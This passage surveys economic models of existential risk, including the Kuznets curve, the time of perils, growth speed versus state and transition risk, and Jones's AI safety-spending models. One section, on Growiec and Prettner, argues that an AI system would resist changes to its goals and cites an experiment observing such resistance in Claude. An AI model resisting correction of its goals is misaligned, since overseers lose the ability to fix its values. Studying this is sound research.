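where ṽ is the value of the future relative to a year's consumption. The numerator is Jones's rule for life-saving work, with the hazard in place of the death rate. The denominator is new, and it is there because consumption is now dangerous. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, about 5 percent of workers belong in safety when δṽ is 0.16, a third when it is 1, and three quarters when it is 2. At 2.5, one more unit of consumption would do as much harm through added risk as it does good, and everyone should work on safety.

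Aschenbrenner calls the difference ε − β the scale effect of existential risk. It is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption and safety output both grow by 1 percent. When it is positive, safety output has to grow faster than consumption to keep the hazard from rising.

How much faster safety can grow depends on research. In this model, long-run growth comes from population growth, because more people means more scientists and more ideas. Let R be the growth in output per person that each 1 percent of population growth sustains in the long run. R is low if research quickly runs into diminishing returns. Suppose nearly everyone works on safety and consumption per person stops growing. For each 1 percent of population growth, the scale effect then raises the hazard by ε − β percent, while better safety technology lowers it by β × R percent. If ε − β is larger than β × R, even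 this extreme effort cannot stop the hazard from rising.

The table gives the resulting ranges, with an example for β = 0.3 and R = 0.5.

| Size of ε | Example | Hazard rate under the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Below β | Below 0.3 | Falls to zero whatever γ is |
| Between β and β(1+R) | 0.3 to 0.45 | Falls to zero fast enough for survival only if γ is above 1 |
| Above β(1+R) | Above 0.45 | Catastrophe is certain whatever society does |

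The inverted U arises in the middle range when γ is above one. That range is narrow in the example, but if R were 2 it would stretch from 0.3 to 0.9. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by Jones and Paul Romer that R lies between 0.5 and 2. He adds that more recent work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns to research in many industries, which suggests R is near the low end of that estimate.

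He therefore calls the doomed case "surprisingly possible", but he sets it aside for the rest of the paper, partly because he thinks the middle case is more likely and partly because no decision would affect survival in a doomed world. The second reason is sensible for someone choosing what to do, but it is not evidence that we are in the middle case.

### Aschenbrenner's calibration

To draw the curve, Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, the discount rate at 2 percent and population growth at 1 percent a year. He then adjusted the remaining numbers until one year of the simulation resembled the present, with a year of life worth four times annual consumption, consumption per person growing by about 1 percent a year, around 95 percent of workers producing consumption goods, and a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year.

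Under the model's equations, growth can either start very fast and slow down or start slow and speed up. The simulation uses the second path because it looks more like recorded history. It covers about 1,600 years, with the present at year 600. At first nearly everyone works on consumption and the hazard rises. As people grow richer, workers start moving into safety, and scientists follow later. Unlike in the 2024 version, the hazard keeps rising for some time after this shift begins. It then starts to fall.

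Aschenbrenner says that this was not a formal calibration and that other parameter values produce a similar shape. The shape may be robust, but the chance of survival is sensitive to the parameter values. His formulas give the long-run rate at which the hazard falls for different values of R. The next table keeps his values for the other parameters and assumes that the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls at the long-run rate from the beginning.

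| R | Time for the hazard to halve | Chance of never suffering the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 years | 70% |
| 1 | 620 years | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 years | 3% |

Under Aschenbrenner's theorem, survival is possible in all three rows, though very unlikely in the last. These figures are only as good as the guesses for ε and β, but they show that survival can be unlikely even if the risk curve eventually turns down.

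Another weakness of this version is that it relies on population growth. At 1 percent a year, a population grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand years. If the population stopped growing, research in the model would eventually stop producing growth, and safety technology would stop improving. The 2024 version avoids the problem by assuming that technology grows at a constant rate, which is simpler but leaves the source of growth unexplained.

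### The "time of perils"

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have all argued that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a single dangerous period in which it will either destroy itself or become secure. Aschenbrenner used the curve to support this older idea. In his 2020 abstract, he explains the period economically, as a time when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety.

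Much moral argument depends on whether this is true. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk weakens the claim that reducing it is astronomically important. If each century is worth the same amount and the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, the future is worth four centuries on average. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to four and a half. If the risk is 2 percent in every century, halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 49 centuries to 49 and a half. The gain is half a century in both cases, which is large but not astronomical.

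The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. Halving this century's risk then raises the value of the future from 8,000 centuries to 9,000. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, that the astronomical claim needs a time of perils lasting less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1 percent a century.

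The existential risk Kuznets curve does not always meet that standard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard takes roughly 700 years after the peak to fall below 1 percent a century. In the calculation above with R = 0.5, it takes more than 8,000 years, so the time of perils lasts too long even though the hazard follows an inverted U.

Thorstad considers the curve the best argument for a time of perils, but he does not accept it. His main objection is that Aschenbrenner made the hazard depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for instance, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological material, and consuming less, such as by buying fewer cars, would not reduce it.

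Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their 2024 model is robust to this criticism. Technology (A) now raises the hazard directly, and the curve still appears. Giving up consumption can now mean leaving a dangerous technique unused or paying people to monitor laboratories, as well as buying fewer things.

This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that β exceeds α. Once many people know how to make a pathogen, bans and monitoring have to become more effective faster than the knowledge spreads. Thorstad doubts that extra effort will always be enough, and Harris gives his example of asteroids. Deflecting an asteroid requires new technology that mining companies and armed forces would probably also use, which might increase the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β > α because otherwise no rate of growth could affect whether civilisation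 survives, and they do not estimate either parameter from data. The curve therefore describes how civilisation could survive if safety measures can keep up, and Thorstad is right that the model gives little reason to think they can.

He also objects that real societies may not behave as a planner would, a limitation that Aschenbrenner himself acknowledged.

There may be other ways out of a time of perils. In the discussion under Harris's outline, Wei Dai argued that a civilisation near the limits of technology could build defences against every known danger without worrying about new inventions. Another reader complained that Thorstad had discussed artificial intelligence only in a footnote, when the reader considered it the main reason people believe in a time of perils. An AI system that managed the world's risks might end the period quickly, depending partly on when its values become fixed.

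### If an AI system's values are fixed too early

The planner in these models reacts to danger as it grows. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask what happens if an AI system takes over the important decisions before the danger is apparent. They mostly study systems whose goals conflict with human welfare from the start, but one scenario begins with a system whose goal is human flourishing.

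In that scenario the hazard again rises with consumption and falls with safety output. If the system is corrigible, meaning that its goals can change as people learn more about what is good for them, Growiec and Prettner expect the same inverted U as under human planners. The system would detect the growing risk and shift resources to safety.

If its values were fixed before anyone realised that consumption was dangerous, it might never make that shift. Safety output would then stay at zero, the hazard would rise with consumption, and extinction would eventually be certain. Growiec and Prettner also try milder assumptions, in which the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption or levels off. Extinction is still certain in the long run, because the hazard never falls.

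They expect values to become fixed by default. A system that pursues its current goals has a reason to resist changes to them, because it would stop pursuing those goals if they changed. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues observed such resistance in Anthropic's model Claude. Claude was far less powerful than the system in the scenario, so the experiment is better evidence that a system can resist changes to its goals than that values will become fixed.

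Faster growth would leave less time to notice a mistake. Growiec and Prettner think that output in a fully automated economy could grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. If consumption grew that fast, ε were 0.4, as in Aschenbrenner's illustration, and nobody invested in safety, the hazard would double every seven to ten years. If consumption grew by 2 percent a year, doubling would take almost 90 years.

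The best reply is that a system with fixed values can still change its beliefs. The system in this scenario still wants people to survive but is mistaken about what threatens them. It could discover that a chemical is poisonous or that a weapon is spreading without changing its goals, and it might do so sooner than a government would. Growiec and Prettner answer in part that even a superhuman system could foresee only some of the consequences of its actions, especially if it was profoundly changing the Earth's environment.

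Their objection is stronger for harms that people might disagree about. Besides sudden catastrophes and damage to human bodies, they describe damage to human minds, such as the loss of purpose, social ties and control over one's own life in an automated world. A system with fixed values could observe all of this accurately and still not count it as a harm. More knowledge would not change that, so the system would have no reason to give up consumption to prevent these losses.

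Nobody has a good estimate of the probability that a system with good initial goals would turn out to be impossible to correct. Growiec and Prettner needed this probability when they tried to match well-known experts' overall estimates of the risk from AI. They used values from 1 percent to 90 percent, which they describe as illustrations only.

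## Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

If a society becomes safer once it is rich enough, faster growth should bring the safe years closer. It also brings dangerous technology closer, and speed may be dangerous in itself. In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs, unless policy fails badly or speed itself adds a great deal of risk. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they focus on the growth rate that minimizes this chance, which they say is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which, by implication, they have to choose between consumption and safety.

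### Less time at each level of technology

The argument for speed is simplest when all the danger comes from technology that already exists, such as nuclear arsenals or a widespread ability to make pathogens. This is state risk, which accrues for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. To find X, the hazard added up over all future years, multiply the hazard at each level of technology by the time spent there and add up the results:

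X = ∫ δ(A) × 1/s(A) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which technology passes that level, so 1/s(A) is the time spent there. If technology advances twice as fast at every level, X halves.

Suppose a society normally spends 100 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then 100 years at 0.5 percent, then another 100 at 0.1 percent, after which it is safe.

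| Speed | X | Chance of catastrophe in the first 100 years | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.4 | 10% | 75% |
| Normal | 0.7 | 10% | 50% |
| Double | 0.35 | 26% | 30% |

If growth is twice as fast, people in the first century face almost three times the risk they would at normal speed, even though the total risk is much lower. They could reasonably object to faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in this setting it is concern for the short term that can justify slowing technology down.

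Stopping growth altogether makes an eventual catastrophe certain, because the hazard stays above zero forever. Reversing growth would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924, when the hazard was perhaps much lower. People would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

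A temporary boom does not have the same effect as an acceleration. A society that uses more advanced technology for a year and then returns to its old path must still go through every stage of that path. While the hazard is still rising with technology, the boom only makes that year riskier.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use their simulation with γ = 1.5 to estimate the effect of a lasting jump in technology. If the world moved today to the technology it would otherwise have in ten years, about 22 percent more advanced, the hazard would immediately rise from 0.1 to 0.12 percent a year. But the world would skip ten years of risk, and its chance of never suffering a catastrophe would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, from roughly 65 percent.

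That is a small gain from a very large change. On the same figures, delaying all technology by one year adds one year of exposure to a 0.1 percent annual hazard. A safety measure that causes this delay but cuts the hazard by a tenth offsets the added risk within ten years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people worried about extinction should support safety measures only if these are well targeted and slow progress only a little. Judging by their own numbers, many measures could meet those conditions.

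None of this is a reason to expect later technology to be safer. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration cannot prevent it.

### Getting rich enough sooner

Under the Kuznets curve, faster growth could lower the total risk because safety spending would start sooner. In the planner's model, society starts giving up consumption for safety once technology reaches a certain level. A society with half that level of technology reaches it in 35 years if technology grows by 2 percent a year, and in 17 years if it grows by 4 percent. Later increases in safety spending also come sooner.

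Growth can reduce risk even before it happens, because a planner who expects faster growth has a more valuable future to protect and so accepts less danger today. With the simulation's parameter values, once the planner is spending on safety, a 10 percent rise in the value of the future lowers the chosen hazard by about 7 percent. The effect is limited because the value of the future is already about 70 percent of its maximum when that spending starts. Better growth prospects could therefore lower the hazard at that point by at most about a quarter.

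Philosophers such as Parfit and Ord have argued that people should discount the long-term future less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanent proportional increase in technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in the discount rate. A society might therefore protect its future better by growing richer, even if its moral views don't change.

If γ is below one, however, faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected life. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5, civilisation lasts about 200 years on average, whereas a society that stopped growing when its hazard was 0.1 percent a year would last 1,000. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases.

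Trammell and Aschenbrenner also deny that their argument counts against regulation. In their model, growth lowers risk largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They note that some reactions to calls for heavy AI regulation, such as the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", might imply that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, a view their model does not support.

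### When the step itself is dangerous

New technology may be most dangerous while people are developing it. A virology laboratory might release a pathogen during an experiment, or a new AI system might cause harm as soon as someone switches it on. These are examples of transition risk, which comes from moving to a new level of technology, no matter how long that takes.

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* compared the problem to walking or running a fixed distance in the rain. Running keeps you drier because you spend less time in the rain. If the drops hung motionless, you would hit the same number at any speed.

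In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of technological development raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to cross a given stretch of technology, so the total hazard from that stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1, the case that matches Jones's roulette model, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, so speed doesn't change the total hazard. If ζ is above one, experiments are more dangerous when many run at once, and faster development raises the total.

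A planner would respond to the higher yearly hazard by giving up more consumption for safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to a short burst of development at double speed, with β = 2 and γ = 2. It shows the total hazard from the technology developed during the burst, relative to developing the same technology at normal speed.

| ζ | Safety policy unchanged | Planner responds |
|---|---|---|
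| 0 (state risk only) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.79 |

When the planner responds, the burst lowers the total risk in every row. In general, it lowers the total as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 3 in this example. Until the planner starts paying for safety, the figures for unchanged policy apply.

The planner's response works this well partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing wastewater for new pathogens, for example, protects people equally well however many laboratories are operating, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this advantage, and they call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. It shows that good policy could reverse the effect of speed, but not that it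 would.

If all risk is transition risk, stopping permanently is the safest choice, because society never attempts the later experiments. Slowing down does not reduce the risk at all, because society still attempts every experiment, only later.

### Finding the safest speed

The world probably faces both state risk and transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, in a passage from the December 2025 version of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. In that case, faster growth reduces state risk but adds transition risk. The growth rate that minimizes total risk can be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

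A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose state risk makes up a fraction a of today's hazard and transition risk makes up the rest, b. If safety policy stays the same, moving at s times today's speed multiplies the total hazard from the coming stretch of technology by

a/s + b × s^(ζ−1)

State risk, the first term, grows without limit as the speed s approaches zero, so stopping partway is never the safest choice. If ζ is above one, transition risk increases with speed, and total risk is lowest when s = (a / ((ζ−1)b))^(1/ζ).

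In the discussion under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Trammell supposed, for illustration, that state risk makes up 80 percent of today's hazard. The table compares that case with one where the share is 20 percent, assuming ζ = 2.

| Speed relative to today | Total hazard if 80% is state risk | Total hazard if 20% is state risk |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Same | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Double | 0.8 | 1.7 |
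| Four times | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The safest growth rate is twice today's in the first scenario and half today's in the second. Both rates are positive, so we can't tell whether to speed up or slow down just from knowing that the safest rate is positive.

The safest speed is high if state risk makes up most of the hazard or if ζ is only slightly above one. With 80 percent state risk and ζ = 1.5, it is four times today's speed. A planner's response would raise it further. But nobody has a good estimate of ζ, and Trammell's 80 percent was a rough guess in 2020 about humanity's risks as a whole.

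### Safety measures that need time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration makes catastrophe certain. In it, the hazard rises in proportion to the level of technology, while safety measures improve over time regardless of that level. Civilisation has a chance of surviving if technology grows slowly enough. With faster growth, the hazard may still fall, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

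Ordinary growth rates can produce the same reversal. Suppose laws, treaties and safety research together halve the danger of any given technology every 50 years, and the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent a year. If technology grows by 1 percent a year, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is 77 percent. If it grows by 2 percent, the risk rises faster than the safety measures can reduce it, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

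Many safety measures take time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) mentions economic policies, legal rules, and technical solutions such as vaccines and AI safety research. In its model, harms can become harder to reduce once people use a technology on a large scale. Slower expansion also gives people time to learn whether the technology is harmful.

A commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft replied that safety depends on the resources a society spends on it, so extra time does little for a poor and reckless society. This is a fair point about research that lacks funding, but it is less convincing for treaties or for experiments that take years to run, where more money may not bring results much sooner.

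### Rivalry at any level of wealth

Carl Shulman, who has written about existential risk, objects to assuming a planner at all. In remarks that another reader quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that treating safety policy as one collective decision for the whole world assumes away almost all of the problem. A world that decided this way would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. Real governments spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear one another, and a government that fears conquest may do so however rich its people are.

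Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They argue that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that actual policy is far from optimal even by conventional standards.

The model can also represent governments that give too little weight to the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose policy reflects only 5 percent of that loss, as it might if each country ignored everyone outside its borders. A rough calculation with the simulation's parameter values gives a peak hazard of about 1.5 percent a year, up from just under 0.2 percent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 65 percent to about 2 percent. The hazard still rises and then falls, though, and doubling the growth rate would raise the chance of survival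 to roughly 15 percent.

Shulman's point about rivalry is harder to answer. A richer country can afford more weapons, which gives its rivals more reason to match them. If dangerous spending keeps rising with wealth, safety measures may never outweigh it, however much the economy grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain what kind of policy failure would overturn their conclusion, but they do not show that real policy avoids it.

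Models of races between AI firms give some support to Shulman. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms remain exposed to risk after they stop scaling up. A severe danger then does not stop the race unless the danger grows as technology advances. Raising the danger equally at every level of technology prolongs the race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

More money does not reliably make the race safer either. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but the effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, reverses direction at a certain threshold.

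### Speeding up AI alone

The argument for faster growth assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, or that good policy compensates if it doesn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the pace of all research would. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful technology separate for more than about a decade. Clancy responds that even a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

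Clancy describes how speeding up science in general but not AI could backfire. Suppose a philanthropist makes academic research more productive, and biologists learn sooner how to make powerful bioweapons. AI companies work mostly outside academia, so AI-based defences arrive no earlier. The world then spends more years exposed to the weapons without those defences. If faster science also made the defences arrive sooner, it could shorten the dangerous period.

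How much this matters depends on forecasts of extinction risk, which differ widely. Clancy estimates that subject experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk 140 times as high as that implied by the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. With the experts' figures, one version of his model implies that it is better not to accelerate science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

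Speeding up AI alone may let it advance faster than the laws and safety research that limit its dangers. One reader of the 2019 draft cited AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. Another pointed out that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years and causes a catastrophe, the long-run benefits of growth never arrive.

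In the baseline scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with state risk and transition risk contributing equally to X. Moving at half speed would double the state risk and leave the transition risk unchanged, so X would rise by half if nothing else changed. But safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64 percent. Five extra months of research, completed before the dangerous period, would roughly offset the increase in X from moving at half speed.

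The timing of a slowdown also matters. In the same scenario, three quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months. A pause before then would stop transition risk for as long as the pause lasted. State risk would continue at a lower level and fall as safety research progressed.

These figures favor slowing AI down because they assume that safety research is very productive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes the same 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. If a year of research cut the hazard by only 10 percent, offsetting the added risk of half speed would take almost four extra years. In Gan's scenario the whole period lasts 18 months at full speed, so halving the speed would add only 18 more months and would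 then increase the total risk.

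## How large a safety share the models recommend

Charles Jones has applied the value-of-life reasoning to AI in two papers. *The A.I. Dilemma* asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth, and the answer depends heavily on γ. In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. That answer depends mostly on how much risk the money can remove, which nobody has measured.

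### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones supposes that running an advanced AI system for a year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, a risk figure he admits he made up. Society chooses how many years to run the system. As in his roulette model, it should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because 10 is the ratio of the two percentages. Today a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

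| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is only 5, and society should never turn the system on at any of these values of γ. With logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk, which is a made-up number, therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of explosive growth to none.

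At γ = 2, utility can rise only from 6 to 7, however much consumption grows. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would therefore justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction, compared with staying at today's level forever.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lowers ordinary mortality, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1 percent a year. The rest of a person's life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present well-being. If AI halves the death rate, that value rises to about 67 years. A person would accept up to a 25 percent chance of immediate death for this, even with no gain in consumption. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the same 25 percent for a society with γ = 3 whose AI halves mortality and raises growth to 10 percent.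 Without the fall in mortality, he puts the acceptable risk at 2 percent or less for γ of 2 or 3.

This comparison treats dying of cancer and dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone as the same loss. It also depends on how society values people who do not yet exist. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, assumes that AI would double population growth and tries several ways of valuing a larger population. The acceptable risk it finds ranges from 8 to 52 percent.

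Jones's first model also leaves out growth that would happen without AI. *The AI Dilemma*, another forum post, adds 2 percent growth in the years when the AI is off. In one case this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because society gives up less by switching it off.

### From Covid-19 to a share of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with a comparison to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and he sees little sign that 4 percent was the right amount.

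His second calculation uses the value of a statistical life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

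Jones's model therefore adds effectiveness. At the best level of spending,

safety share / (1 − safety share) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The safety share here is safety spending as a share of GDP. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Risk is the remaining chance of extinction. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent.

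For the full model, Jones assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it to 0.75 percent. He sets γ at 2 and places no value on future generations. The table gives his recommended shares, and its last three cases are calculated from his equation.

| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP | Remaining risk |
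|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk strikes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |
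| Risk is 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Spending can remove at most a tenth of the risk | 0% | 1% |
| A year's GDP removes a tenth of the avoidable risk | 0% | 1% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameter values, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Recommended safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. The recommendation was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

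### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

These percentages conflict with Jones's own estimate of what removing the risk is worth. He describes them as shares of GDP that society pays every year until the risk strikes. In the baseline, paying 15.8 percent for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and removes two thirds of the avoidable risk. But he estimates that removing all of the avoidable risk is worth only 60 percent of one year's GDP.

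The figures conflict because his equation includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, the recommended share in the baseline is zero. Spending a full year's GDP on safety would cost each person about $86,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life.

His equation would be correct for a single payment if safety spending were ten times as effective as he describes. Society would then pay 15.8 percent of one year's GDP in total, or about 1.6 percent a year over the decade.

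Heavy spending can still be justified if the risk is larger. When every year's cost is included, the shares recommended for risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent apply instead to risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates would justify spending about 8 or 16 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Counting one future generation would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP even if the risk were only 1 percent.

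His stated assumptions do not imply that a selfish society facing a 1 percent risk should spend heavily. Optimal spending would also be zero in most of his simulations, since none has a risk above 2 percent.

### Greater wealth or greater danger

The condition separates two reasons a society might raise its safety share. People may have grown richer, which raises the value of life relative to consumption, or they may believe the danger has grown. The existential risk Kuznets curve depends on the first reason, but the share could rise entirely because of the second.

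The next table shows the baseline recomputed with Jones's equation. In the cases where income doubles, it stays doubled for life. A 10 percent risk gives the same shares if all ten years of cost are counted, so the accounting problem does not affect the comparison.

| Case | Share of GDP if γ = 2 | Share of GDP if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 19% |
| Income doubles, safety costs the same | 18% | 14% |
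| Income doubles, safety costs twice as much | 24% | 17% |
| Risk doubles, income unchanged | 23% | 28% |

At γ = 2, doubling income raises the share only from 16 to 18 percent if the cost of safety measures stays the same. The value of life relative to consumption more than doubles, but the richer society already removes 92 percent of the avoidable risk, so further spending achieves less. Safety spending in dollars rises 2.3-fold, a wealth elasticity of about 1.2.

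Safety could also become more expensive as incomes rise, for instance because researchers' pay rises. If the cost of safety doubles, the recommended share rises to 24 percent, slightly more than when the risk doubles.

At γ = 0.5, greater wealth lowers the share whether or not safety becomes more expensive, while greater danger still raises it. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper in 2025, argued that the evidence on the value of life does not support Jones's γ of 2. He cited studies in which the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. In Jones's framework, that implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8.

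Lashkari's list includes the Costa and Kahn study, which Jones interprets the opposite way. If Lashkari is right, Jones's argument for spending a lot on safety today would still hold, and the baseline safety share would go up, but the share would not grow with wealth as predicted.

### Whether the money would work

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest number in the model. A 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent in the rough calculation and by 0.275 percent, about 27 times as much, in the full model's baseline. Jones gives no data for either figure. In his equation, the recommended share falls to zero if spending a year's GDP on safety would remove less than about 15 percent of the avoidable risk.

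Lashkari also doubted that anyone knows what the money would buy. During the pandemic, the deaths and the costs of preventing them were fairly clear, but the risk from AI is more speculative and it is uncertain what the investment would involve. He found climate change a more concrete comparison, and put current American spending on preventing it at roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent, presumably of GDP.

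The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. Jones treats reducing the risk and AI development as separate, and lets income grow at the same rate however much society spends on safety.

Slowing AI can still count as safety spending, because society gives up output to lower risk. Jones lists slowing down and concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research among the possible strategies. But society would then lose growth and perhaps medical progress, which by his earlier argument could be worth a large risk.

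Safety spending might even increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the case for more funding, observed that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's simulations include the possibility that spending is useless, but not that it is harmful. They cover a wide range of effectiveness, but Jones chose the range himself, and its midpoint assumes that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove about half of the avoidable risk.

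The first dollars spent on safety probably achieve more than the average dollar. In Jones's formula, returns diminish slowly, and spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years removes only 7 percent of the avoidable risk. If a few cheap measures could remove much more, a modest budget would be worthwhile even where the optimal budget under the formula is zero. Early spending could also show which measures work, a benefit the model leaves out because it assumes society chooses its budget only once. These are good reasons to spend more than a trivial amount, but they don't support spending 16 percent of GDP.

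Safety research looks far more effective in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models how an AI developer divides its computing capacity. The developer starts with 50 percent for making models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. In the same 18-month scenario as before, moving capacity from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent and gives customers 11.5 percent less service than they would otherwise have received in that period. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

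Gan describes these figures as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so they aren't evidence that safety research works this well. Unlike the planner in the growth models, the developer in Gan's baseline should do more of its safety research early, when its models are weaker and it has less computing capacity, and let safety shrink relative to customer use as the company grows.

This happens partly because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, and the danger ends when the period does. Gan also assumes that learning depends on the share of capacity devoted to safety rather than the amount, so a small developer learns as much from a given share as a large one. A developer that started with a high safety share could therefore be right to lower it over time.

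### Recommended and actual spending

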